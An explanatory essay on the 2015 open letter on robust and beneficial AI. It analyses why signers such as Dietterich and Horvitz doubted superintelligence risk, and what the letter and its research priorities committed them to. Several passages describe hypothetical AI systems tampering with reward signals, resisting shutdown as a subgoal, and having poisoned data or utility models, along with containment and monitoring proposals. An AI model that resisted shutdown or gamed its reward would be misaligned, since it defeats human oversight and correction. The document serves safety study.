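# AI researchers who backed robustness research in 2015 while doubting superintelligence fears

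## The 2015 letter and the fears behind it

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation headed by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research to make artificial intelligence (AI) "robust and beneficial". Its full title is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter*, shortened here to the 2015 letter. Many of the best-known people in the field signed it, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook; the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun; and the founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. So did Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft and a former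 AAAI president.

Both men also said in 2015 that a runaway superintelligence was unlikely or a long way off, which is hard to reconcile with reading the letter as a warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The right reading matters because people can easily cite a list of eminent names as evidence of what experts feared.

### The terms

Superintelligence means a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Human-level AI would only need to match people across most cognitive tasks.

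An intelligence explosion is one supposed route from the lower bar to the higher. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). An AI that is good enough at designing AI builds a better one, which is also a better designer and builds a better one still. Ability climbs very fast, perhaps too fast for anyone to intervene. This only works if the machines get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. A sceptic can doubt that they would, in which case the climb levels off. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the idea as the singularity, the point at which the "human era will be ended".

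An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The worst fear about AI is that an intelligence explosion will produce a superintelligence, people will lose control of it, and humanity will go extinct. But a computer virus that nobody can stop is a loss of control without any superintelligence, and a person can take that seriously while thinking the rest of the scenario is science fiction.

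Robustness is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs, its surroundings or its designers' assumptions turn out differently than expected. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the published version of the longer list of research directions attached to the letter (the priorities document), explains why it is hard to achieve. Even a system that has been mathematically proven correct can go wrong, because the proof shows only that if the environment satisfies assumption φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirement ψ. In practice, φ may be false or ψ may be a poor requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its bin on the floor and cleans up the same dirt. The engineers should have asked for a clean floor. Researchers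 can worry about failures like this without holding any view on the singularity.

### How extinction fears reached the news

Until 2014, few people besides some philosophers, science-fiction writers and technologists discussed these questions. That year Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, about what happens once machines are more intelligent than people. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces the posts. On 24 October, answering an audience question at an MIT event, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes the remark in full.

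In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking followed with a warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He was answering a question about the software he used to speak. His argument was Good's intelligence explosion in lay terms: such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

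Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher. By the end of 2014, the public had heard a lot about extinction by AI, but not much of it from people who built AI systems.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Institute had meanwhile been planning a meeting to bring the two groups together. It took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, by which nobody may pass on another participant's remarks without permission. About 70 researchers came, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, provided the money and organisational support.

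Superintelligence was one of several topics on the programme. After a morning of overview talks, four long sessions covered the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. The third, on Sunday afternoon, was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke at it, as did Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Vinge sat on the panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued that superintelligence was dangerous. Dietterich was instead on the law and ethics panel on Monday morning, with Google's general counsel. Horvitz was on the scientific organising committee, although the participants' booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has no entry for him.

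The news agency Pressenza later reported that most of the AI researchers at the conference expected human-level AI before 2060. This is a second-hand account of a self-selected gathering. Human-level AI is also a lower threshold than superintelligence, so a researcher could expect it within 45 years and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow.

### When the letter came out, and who signed

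The letter circulated at the conference, as one attendee noted on a page of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's centre at Oxford. It became public on 11 January, when Galef (2015) announced it for the Institute in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced the whole text under the same date.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the page that hosts the letter, gives its publication date as 28 October 2015. The letter was already out by January, and the October date does not mark a revision, because the four paragraphs on the page match CSER's January copy word for word. Other dates on the Institute's site are also unreliable. Its main page on the January conference is dated 12 October 2015, and its page on Musk's gift went up a week after the announcement.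 The letter's date matters because Dietterich and Horvitz published their essay on AI risks in the October 2015 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. The October date would suggest that they signed the letter after airing their doubts, but they signed it about nine months before the essay appeared.

The number of signatures reported for the letter depends heavily on the date. CSER counted "over 70" on 11 January. A week later the total had passed 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015). Russell and his co-authors gave "nearly 7000" when the priorities document appeared in the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine*. The letter's own page now shows both "over 8,000" in the text and 11,251 on the counter above it.

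The first 70 or so signers are the most interesting, along with the other researchers whom the Institute lists by name and position. CSER described the early signers as AI scientists and AI safety researchers, and many of them had been in San Juan. Thousands more signed later, and the total of 11,251 is very little evidence of who they were, so it would be a mistake to read it as a count of experts.

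### Musk's gift

On 15 January, four days after the letter came out, Musk announced that he would give the Institute $10 million for a worldwide research grant programme. According to CSER's notice of the gift (CSER, 2015), most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related fields such as economics, law and ethics.

Musk presented the gift as a response to the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the statement reposted by Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, and he added that he agreed with them. In a video released with the announcement, he said that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. Popular Science added the remark to an article that had been arguing that the letter was nothing to be afraid of. Within a week, the letter's most famous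 signer had publicly linked it to the possibility of permanent catastrophe. That does not show that the researchers he was agreeing with had meant anything of the kind.

### Dietterich and Horvitz

Both men were established figures in AI who knew the subject well when they expressed their doubts. Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was one of the founders of machine learning as a field. He is best known for ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of many models to get a better answer than any single model gives, and much of his applied work concerns ecology and ecosystem management. AIhub's *AI profiles an interview with Thomas Dietterich* (2019) lists his term as AAAI president as 2014 to 2016, so he held the office when he signed the letter and when the essay appeared. Earlier, he was the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society.

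Horvitz earned degrees in medicine and computer science from Stanford. He directed Microsoft's research laboratories and later became the company's Chief Scientific Officer, according to his Microsoft biography. He had been thinking about public fears of AI for longer than most of his colleagues. In 2009, as president of AAAI, he told The New York Times that the association would sooner or later have to make some kind of statement because so many people were worried about intelligent machines. He was critical of the worry, saying that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resonated with that of the Rapture.

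### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The statement he had in mind came from a panel that AAAI set up in 2008 to study the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Selman co-chaired it, and AAAI lists 25 members, including Dietterich. They conferred by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. They chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA experiments.

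Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarised the results that August. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had looked into these questions suggested outreach to tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and to share the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". The co-chairs also played down the comparison with 1975, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

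The same report still recommended research. Panelists agreed that it would be valuable to find ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion, starting with a better definition, to help show how likely it was. The panel considered other worries more immediate: privacy, criminals and hostile governments using AI, and legal liability when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, who attended, told The New York Times that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, especially about the vast amounts of data collected on people's personal lives.

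This is nearly the same position that puzzles people about the 2015 signers, and it predates the letter by six years. At least eight of the 25 panelists were among the letter's prominent signers: Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman, Mitchell, Margaret Boden, Oren Etzioni, Alan Mackworth and David Parkes. The letter also lists the panel among the projects that led up to it. The eight may not all have held the panel's majority view, because the co-chairs reported a general mood and did not record individual opinions or publish a vote.

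In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the San Juan session, Selman recalled that the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He said a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. The main cause, he said, was that machine perception had begun to work after more than 50 years of trying. Researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that machines would eventually be able to see and hear, and now they could. More researchers saw human-level AI "and beyond" as approaching, though they had no consensus on what to do about it. Selman suggested building safeguards into AI systems to keep their behaviour within acceptable bounds.

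That is one insider's impression, with no figures to support "a good fraction". It suggests that a researcher could have changed their mind a lot between 2009 and 2015 about how fast AI was advancing, but much less about whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Such a person might well have signed the 2015 letter. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who thought the danger from superintelligence was real and grave, signed the same four paragraphs as Dietterich and Horvitz.

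## What the letter's text committed its signers to

The 2015 letter is about 400 words long, and much of it is background on how AI researchers came to study agents (systems that perceive and act on their surroundings). Apart from the background, signers agreed that AI research is progressing steadily, so its effect on society will probably grow; that the benefits could be huge; that researchers should work out how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls"; and that research on making AI robust and beneficial is important and timely, with some directions that people can pursue today.

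Few AI researchers in 2015 would have disputed any of this. Steady progress is compatible with human-level AI in twenty years or in two hundred. Galef's announcement for the Institute made the stronger claim of "rapid progress". The letter's case for AI's benefits is that everything civilisation offers comes from human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence might help to end disease and poverty. People who fear superintelligence often start from the same premise and conclude that something much more intelligent than us could take it all away, but the letter does not include that conclusion.

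The letter's only word for things going wrong is "pitfalls", and it gives no examples. A signer could have had in mind unemployment, faulty self-driving cars, or the end of the world. The main recommendation, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is nearly as open to interpretation. An engineer at a car company would read it as ordinary quality control, while someone like Yudkowsky would read it as a problem that must be solved for humanity to survive.

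The letter's signers asked for more research, much of it in their own field. They did not ask anyone to slow down, stop or regulate AI. The body of the letter, as posted on the Future of Life Institute's page, does not mention human-level AI or contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "risk", "danger" or "safety". The word "control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering.

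The letter contains no pledge to keep AI from growing "beyond humanity's control", although Statt (2015) told CNET's readers that the experts had made one, in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*. Popular Science complained about such coverage and said that the letter, even at its most ominous, was "not ominous at all".

Even signers could remember the letter as making stronger claims than it did. One signer, writing for Slate, attributed three claims to it. The first was that the foremost goal of AI research was to build systems that perceive and act at or above human level. The letter actually refers to agents that "perceive and act in some environment" and doesn't specify how well they do so. The signer's account also described AI research as advancing "very quickly".

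### The research in the priorities document

The attachment is much longer and more specific than the letter. The Future of Life Institute's January copy was last updated on 23 January 2015, twelve days after the letter came out, so the first signers presumably saw an earlier draft. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided it into short-term priorities, which cover economics, law and ethics, and computer science, and long-term priorities, which cover only computer science.

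In economics, Russell and his co-authors wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how this would affect wages. They also asked which policies would help people flourish in a heavily automated society. They noted that some groups have lived without needing to work, from the aristocrats of antiquity to many citizens of present-day Qatar, and that it would be useful to know why some did well and others did not.

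Their best legal example is liability for self-driving cars. If these cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths, the manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Russell and his co-authors cited a proposal by Ryan Calo, a law professor, for a Federal Robotics Commission. Calo and the computer scientist Daniel Weld also signed the letter, according to the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015). Other short-term questions concern privacy and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law.

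The document divides computer science research into verification, validity, security and control. Each area has a short-term and a long-term part, and the long-term parts come closest to the superintelligence fears of 2014.

**Verification** answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Engineers write down formally what a program must do and then prove that it does so. Russell and his co-authors gave the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against such a specification. AI is harder to verify than ordinary software, which runs on a machine its designers fully understand. A robot works in surroundings they know only in part, and a learning system keeps changing after they have finished it.

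The long-term version concerns systems that rewrite themselves, possibly many times. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A program that must prove its improved successor reasons soundly before installing it therefore has no straightforward way to do so if the successor uses the same formal system. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left open whether anyone could get around this.

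**Validity** is about whether the engineers built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again lacks validity. Russell and his co-authors worried that, in the long term, a system that acts powerfully across many areas of life could make the same kind of mistake. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. Even converting a body of law into a formula is far beyond current ability, and the result would be unsatisfactory because lawmakers assume that people will interpret the law flexibly.

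A capable enough system trained with rewards might tamper with the reward signal instead of doing the task. One possible approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what people want by observing what they do.

**Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system. The fairly conventional short-term work is to prevent software flaws like the Heartbleed bug and to use machine learning to detect intruders. In the long term, the threat might come from the system itself. Engineers may want to run a very capable system whose behaviour they do not trust in a sealed environment, which Russell and his co-authors called a container. Russell and his co-authors suggested designing the system and its container together if a container that works for any system proves too difficult.

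**Control** is the fallback: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The short-term example is a car that must hand the driving back to a person. The long-term problem is switching a system off. If an AI system selects whatever actions best complete its task, avoiding shutdown becomes a natural subgoal, even without malice or a survival instinct, because being switched off would prevent it from completing the task. Russell and his co-authors used the term "corrigible" for systems that do not behave this way, and considered research on them tractable. They also repeated the argument that many different goals would lead a system to acquire resources.

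This last part clearly reflects worries about superintelligence. Seven of the 95 references are to papers by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. But Russell and his co-authors also cited Horvitz's 1987 paper on reasoning with limited computing resources, and listed that subject under long-term research. In the short-term half, they quoted Weld and Etzioni, who had written in 1994 that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless someone could make them safe. A researcher with no interest in superintelligence could find his own work listed as a priority, which would make the list easy for him to approve of.

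### The home-insurance argument

Russell and his co-authors argued that long-term robustness research deserved a modest investment, even though someone who thinks human-level AI is a long way off might accept only the short-term half and consider the rest a waste of money. They noted that some researchers aim to build systems that learn with human-like breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The probability of these researchers succeeding only has to be "non-negligible" to justify the investment, they argued, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

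Few would say with great confidence that the probability is negligible, they added, because confident dismissals have a bad record. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called getting power from atoms "moonshine", and in 1956 the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called space travel "utter bilge". These cases are hand-picked, and a sceptic could answer with a list of technologies that experts promised and never delivered. Such a list would be a reason to think the probability is low, but the argument holds even if it is.

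A better objection is that the comparison skips a step. In home insurance, the unlikely event is a fire, which is bad by definition. Here, the unlikely event is that AI research succeeds, which might be wonderful. To get from success to a case for spending money, one has to multiply several quantities:

p × q × r × L > C

where p is the probability that researchers build such systems, q is the probability that this goes badly without the extra research, r is the probability that the research would prevent the harm, L is the size of the loss and C is the cost of the research.

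Suppose, for illustration, that p, q and r are each 10% and the loss is $100 billion. The research is then worth 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 billion, or $100 million. A $10 million programme would be a bargain, even for someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that the systems arrive and things go badly. If q is one in ten thousand instead, the research is worth $100,000 and the programme is a waste. So a "non-negligible" probability is not enough by itself to justify the programme, but a researcher can easily support the long-term half while believing that a disaster almost certainly will not happen.

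### The passage on superintelligence

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark discuss superintelligence and the intelligence explosion by name in only one passage, at the end of the long-term part on control. They do not give a probability for either or say that either is likely. They report that earlier and current projects on the future of AI had identified research on these possibilities as potentially valuable for keeping control in the long term, and support this with two quotations, one from a text Horvitz co-wrote and one from a text he wrote alone.

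One quotation comes from Horvitz and Selman's report on the 2008–09 AAAI panel. It includes the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis replaces the words that extended that scepticism to a singularity and large-scale loss of control. The omission makes the panel look somewhat less dismissive than it was.

The other is from a memo of the previous year, Horvitz's *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014). It set out topics for a century-long programme of studies at Stanford, including the loss of control of AI systems. The passage in the priorities document starts partway through a sentence: "we could one day lose control of AI systems" if superintelligences emerge and go against people's wishes, and such systems "would threaten humanity". Horvitz then asks whether such outcomes are possible, how they might arise, and what research investments would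 help people to understand and address the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

In the memo, the sentence begins "Some have speculated that". Russell and his co-authors replaced those words with their own, writing that the Stanford study highlighted "concerns over the possibility" of such an event. Their wording still presents the event as a possibility, not a forecast, but readers could easily think Horvitz was voicing his own fear when he was describing other people's.

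The wording of the last question also differs. In the memo as Stanford now posts it, Horvitz asks what research would help to address "concerns about the rise of a dangerous superintelligence". The priorities document quotes him as asking how to address "the possibility of the rise" of one. He may have revised the memo after Russell and his co-authors quoted it. The posted version fits better with the next passage, which they left out. It says that anxieties about loss of control need attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could reduce them either by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely.

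Loss of control is one of 18 topics in Horvitz's memo, which also covers privacy, warfare, neuroscience and the slow adoption of AI in hospitals. Under another heading, Horvitz asked whether anxiety about losing control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or stop important AI research. He expected delays and missed opportunities to keep outweighing the concerns people had raised about AI. He wanted researchers to study superintelligence and thought they might show there was nothing to worry about.

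Russell and his co-authors also wrote that work in this area could "extend or critique" the approaches that MIRI and similar groups had begun. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the document. The closest phrase is the one about threatening humanity, in the quotation from Horvitz.

### Whether signers endorsed the attachment

It is not obvious that people who signed the four-paragraph letter also endorsed the longer document. Russell and his co-authors, who wrote that document, thought they more or less had. In *AI Magazine*, they described the signatures as "in support of the research priorities outlined here", and they kept the phrase in a February 2016 copy.

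The letter supports a weaker reading. Signers agreed that the attachment "gives many examples" of research that can help to maximise the benefits of AI. A signer could agree with that and still think some of the examples were poor. A footnote in the 2016 copy fits this reading, since it describes the article as giving examples of the type of research the letter advocates.

The document also kept changing after people had signed, so nobody who signed in January could have endorsed the new passages in the *AI Magazine* version. That version has a new question about whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists. It also has a new conclusion, in which Russell and his co-authors "vigorously contest" the charge that their agenda is anti-AI and say AI researchers have a duty to ensure that the impact of AI is beneficial.

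Signing the letter is best read as support for research of this general kind, including some long-term research, and not as an endorsement of individual passages. Most of the thousands who signed later may never have opened the attachment. But Russell and his co-authors thanked Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman for feedback, so these three very likely knew that the document included research on superintelligence, and they signed anyway. Their feedback doesn't show that they agreed with the document, but even if they agreed with every word, they would only have accepted that the probability of very capable AI was not negligible and that research into the possible problems was worth a modest sum.

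### The range of names

The Future of Life Institute lists 86 prominent signers. Five, including Yudkowsky and Soares, were at MIRI, and another five were at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. These ten had made the dangers of advanced AI a large part of their work or worked alongside people who had. The list also includes Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Both are well-known sceptics about runaway superintelligence.

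Many of the other signers had no obvious connection with the dispute. They include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the geneticist George Church, Jen-Hsun Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Moshe Vardi, editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine that published Dietterich and Horvitz's essay. If all the signers meant what they signed, the letter can commit them only to views they shared. Those views cannot include a belief that superintelligence threatens humanity, because some signers rejected it.

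A signature is still some evidence that the signer feared existential risk. People who worried about extinction had more reason to sign than people who did not, especially as the organisation asking them was known for its interest in existential risk. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong this evidence is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of AI researchers fear existential risk from AI, and that 60% of those who fear it would sign the letter, along with 40% of those who do not.

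Out of 1,000 researchers, 300 are fearful and 180 of them sign. Of the other 700, 280 sign. That makes 460 signatures, of which 180 come from fearful researchers:

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%

If somebody signed, the estimated probability that they fear superintelligence rises from 30% to 39%, so they are still more likely than not to be unafraid. If they had the chance to sign and declined, it falls to 22%.

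Suppose the text had named extinction, as a widely signed statement did in 2023, and only 10% of the unafraid had signed it. They would have supplied 70 signatures instead of 280, and the fearful would have made up 180 of the 250 signers, or 72%, even though no researcher's beliefs had changed. How strongly a signature indicates fear depends on how much more likely a fearful researcher is to sign than an unafraid one. The fearful are one and a half times as likely to sign the mild letter and six times as likely to sign the stark one.

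The second case assumes slightly too many fearful researchers would sign, since some of them would also balk at the stronger wording. If only 45% of them signed it, the figure would be 66%, still far above 39%. Changing the 30% starting estimate would matter more. It is a placeholder for what researchers in general believed, and for somebody on MIRI's staff the right starting estimate would be so high that a signature would barely change it.

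The letter's wording shows what its signers were willing to accept but not what else they believed, whether they were worried or sceptical. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) discussed a much starker article, whose four authors warned that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". All four also signed the 2015 letter, which the newsletter's writer found "rather modest". A reader could not tell from the letter alone that these four were more worried than Etzioni.

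## What Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in their 2015 essay

Nine months after the letter came out, two of its signers, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), published a three-page essay, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*. Without mentioning the letter, they gave their view of how likely people were to lose control of AI, offered a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, and described five kinds of risk that they considered more pressing.

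### The January version

An earlier version of the essay, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), appeared on 26 January 2015, fifteen days after the letter became public. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote it as a guest post for the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-term computing research. AAAI was holding its winter meeting in Austin that week.

Both versions open in much the same way, with the examples of route planning, talking phones, search engines and hospitals, but they introduce the fears about AI differently. In the January version, Dietterich and Horvitz moved directly from AI's successes to its risks. They attributed the idea of a superintelligence that threatens humanity to "some comments", and added that new technologies naturally generate new anxieties.

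In October, Dietterich and Horvitz began by describing "slow, yet steady progress" on separate "wedges" of intelligence, such as vision and planning, and surprisingly little progress on general intelligence. They now attributed the fear for humanity's survival to prominent people, mostly from outside computer science, and cited Bostrom's book. They dropped the remark about anxieties and made a technical objection instead.

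Dietterich and Horvitz were already writing calmly about superintelligence in January, two weeks after the letter came out. That counts against the idea that the letter and the essay differ because the two men signed in alarm and became less worried over the summer.

### From the benefits to loss of control

Dietterich and Horvitz began the October essay with the benefits of AI. They thought existing technology could prevent many thousands of deaths from road accidents and medical errors. After a paragraph on slow progress, they devoted three sentences to the intelligence explosion, which they also called an "intelligence chain reaction".

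Dietterich and Horvitz described the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems repeatedly improve their own intelligence. They objected that such a process "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity sets on learning and reasoning, although they admitted that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work. They also conceded that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies".

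They then described a danger that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Someone might give an autonomous program access to machines that synthesise billions of biologically active molecules, to a large part of the world's financial markets, to major weapons systems, or to online markets where it can hire people and other machines. Without careful oversight and fail-safes, such a program could be especially dangerous, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent".

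Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists must keep studying how people might lose control of AI "via any pathway". They thought this work should go on "even if we judge" the danger to be "very small and far in the future". But they thought it was more important for researchers to concentrate on near-term problems.

### The five risks

The first risk Dietterich and Horvitz list is bugs. Errors in ordinary software have already killed people, but careful testing has made the software in autopilots and spacecraft very reliable, and they wanted AI to meet the same standard. They thought this would be difficult because it is hard to guarantee the behaviour of a system that has learned from data, and because AI systems will meet situations that nobody planned for. A car or a home robot has to perform well even when its inputs are surprising or confusing, which is what the letter means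 by robustness. They suggested adding a second process that continually monitors the main one, checks its actions against the designer's core intentions, and intervenes or raises an alarm.

Dietterich and Horvitz's next worry is cyberattacks. AI software is as vulnerable to viruses as any other software, and it gives attackers new targets. They can tamper with the data from which a system learns, or with its utility model, which records how much it values one outcome over another. A system with an altered utility model might work perfectly while pursuing the wrong ends. Dietterich and Horvitz argue that before people put AI in control of high-stakes decisions, they must be confident that it can survive a large-scale attack.

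Dietterich and Horvitz named their third risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Their example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport "as quickly as possible". A car that took this literally might drive at 125 mph and endanger pedestrians. They wanted AI systems to work out what people intend, consider whether most people would find the requested behaviour normal or reasonable, stop and ask when necessary, and always stay open to feedback.

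They also remarked that many stories about out-of-control superintelligences are variations on this theme. This is close to the view of the people they were disagreeing with. The priorities document describes the same failure in its robot vacuum cleaner example, and Bostrom's readers would recognise it. The two sides differ over how capable the misinstructed machine might become. Dietterich and Horvitz required the system to stay open to feedback, but did not discuss the priorities document's point that a capable system might resist being switched off.

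Shared autonomy, their fourth topic, means that control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. They were enthusiastic about such partnerships. Players of the online game Foldit, working with computers, took only three weeks to find a protein structure that neither could have found alone. But a person who has not been paying close attention does not know what is happening when they take over, and may decide badly. Dietterich and Horvitz blamed some airline accidents on this kind of misunderstanding, and in a footnote they cited China Airlines Flight 006, a jumbo jet that plunged towards the Pacific in 1985 after its captain switched off the autopilot. AI might help by predicting when it will need a person and giving that person the necessary information in time.

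The last risk Dietterich and Horvitz discussed was economic. They thought automation was at least partly responsible for the growing gap between GDP per head and median wages, and they wanted policies to share the gains broadly. In a video that *Communications of the ACM* released with the essay, Dietterich asked whether jobs would disappear and whether a very small fraction of the population would control AI and take all the profit.

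None of the five risks requires a machine as intelligent as a person. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that existing research was already addressing the first four, but that more effort was needed. They wrote that the economic questions would also require help from colleagues in other disciplines.

### How small, and how far in the future

Linn's announcement of the essay for Microsoft, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, quoted the "very small and far in the future" sentence in full. The sentence is ambiguous. "Even if we judge" might report Dietterich and Horvitz's own judgement, or it might only mean that computer scientists should investigate whatever they think of the odds. The objection from complexity a few lines earlier favours the first reading. So does the video, in which Dietterich said there was no reason to expect "some sort of threshold phenomenon" and made fun of the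 idea that enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction. He called the short-term fears "definitely justified".

They gave no number, and "very small" covers too wide a range to guide funding decisions. It could describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million. With the earlier calculation's $100 billion loss and 10% chance that research would prevent it, the first risk would justify spending up to $10 million on research, and the second only $10,000.

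The words "via any pathway" are harder to reconcile with the rest. If a fairly stupid program in charge of financial markets could be especially dangerous, the danger does not obviously lie far in the future. Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" in his January 2015 article *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*, but he put algorithmic traders crashing the economy among the near-term concerns. Dietterich and Horvitz may have assumed that sensible people would not give a program control of such resources, or they may have been thinking of a lasting loss of control. Near the end they asked for research on "even temporary losses of control", which suggests the latter but does not settle the question.

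Dietterich and Horvitz's request for "deeper study" of superintelligence is consistent with their doubts. A person can think a risk is very small and still not trust the estimate, especially after admitting that nobody has done the formal work. They named the 2008–09 AAAI panel and the Stanford programme as models for the study. If the study found a significant risk, researchers would have to develop safety practices to neutralise or minimise it. This plan is more cautious than the one in the priorities document, in which Russell and his co-authors wanted some people to start on the control problem straight away.

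Dietterich and Horvitz believed that catastrophe from superintelligence was improbable, and they gave a reason. How much a reader should share their confidence depends on how good that reason is.

### Why complexity might stop an explosion

Computational complexity is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote only one sentence about it in the essay, so their argument needs more explanation.

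Suppose a computer has to find the right settings for n yes-or-no variables and can only do so by trying every combination. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so the search takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The table shows how long this takes on a computer that tries a billion combinations a second, and on one a thousand times faster.

| Variables | Combinations | Billion tries a second | A thousand times faster |
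|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 quintillion | 37 years | 13 days |

In 13 days the slower computer can handle 50 variables and the faster one 60. A thousandfold increase in speed adds only ten variables, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, a machine that becomes k times faster gains log₂ k variables. If an AI doubled its speed with every generation, each generation could handle only one more variable than the last.

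Many problems can be solved by much better methods than trying everything. But for a large family of problems, which computer scientists call NP-hard, nobody has found a method that avoids this kind of growth in every case. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. Littman wrote that most of the computational problems people associate with human intelligence belong to this family. He thought the intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates" what computer scientists know. He also said many of his colleagues had signed the letter to support avoiding the pitfalls of AI, and he complained that the press took it as an admission that they might be creating something uncontrollable.

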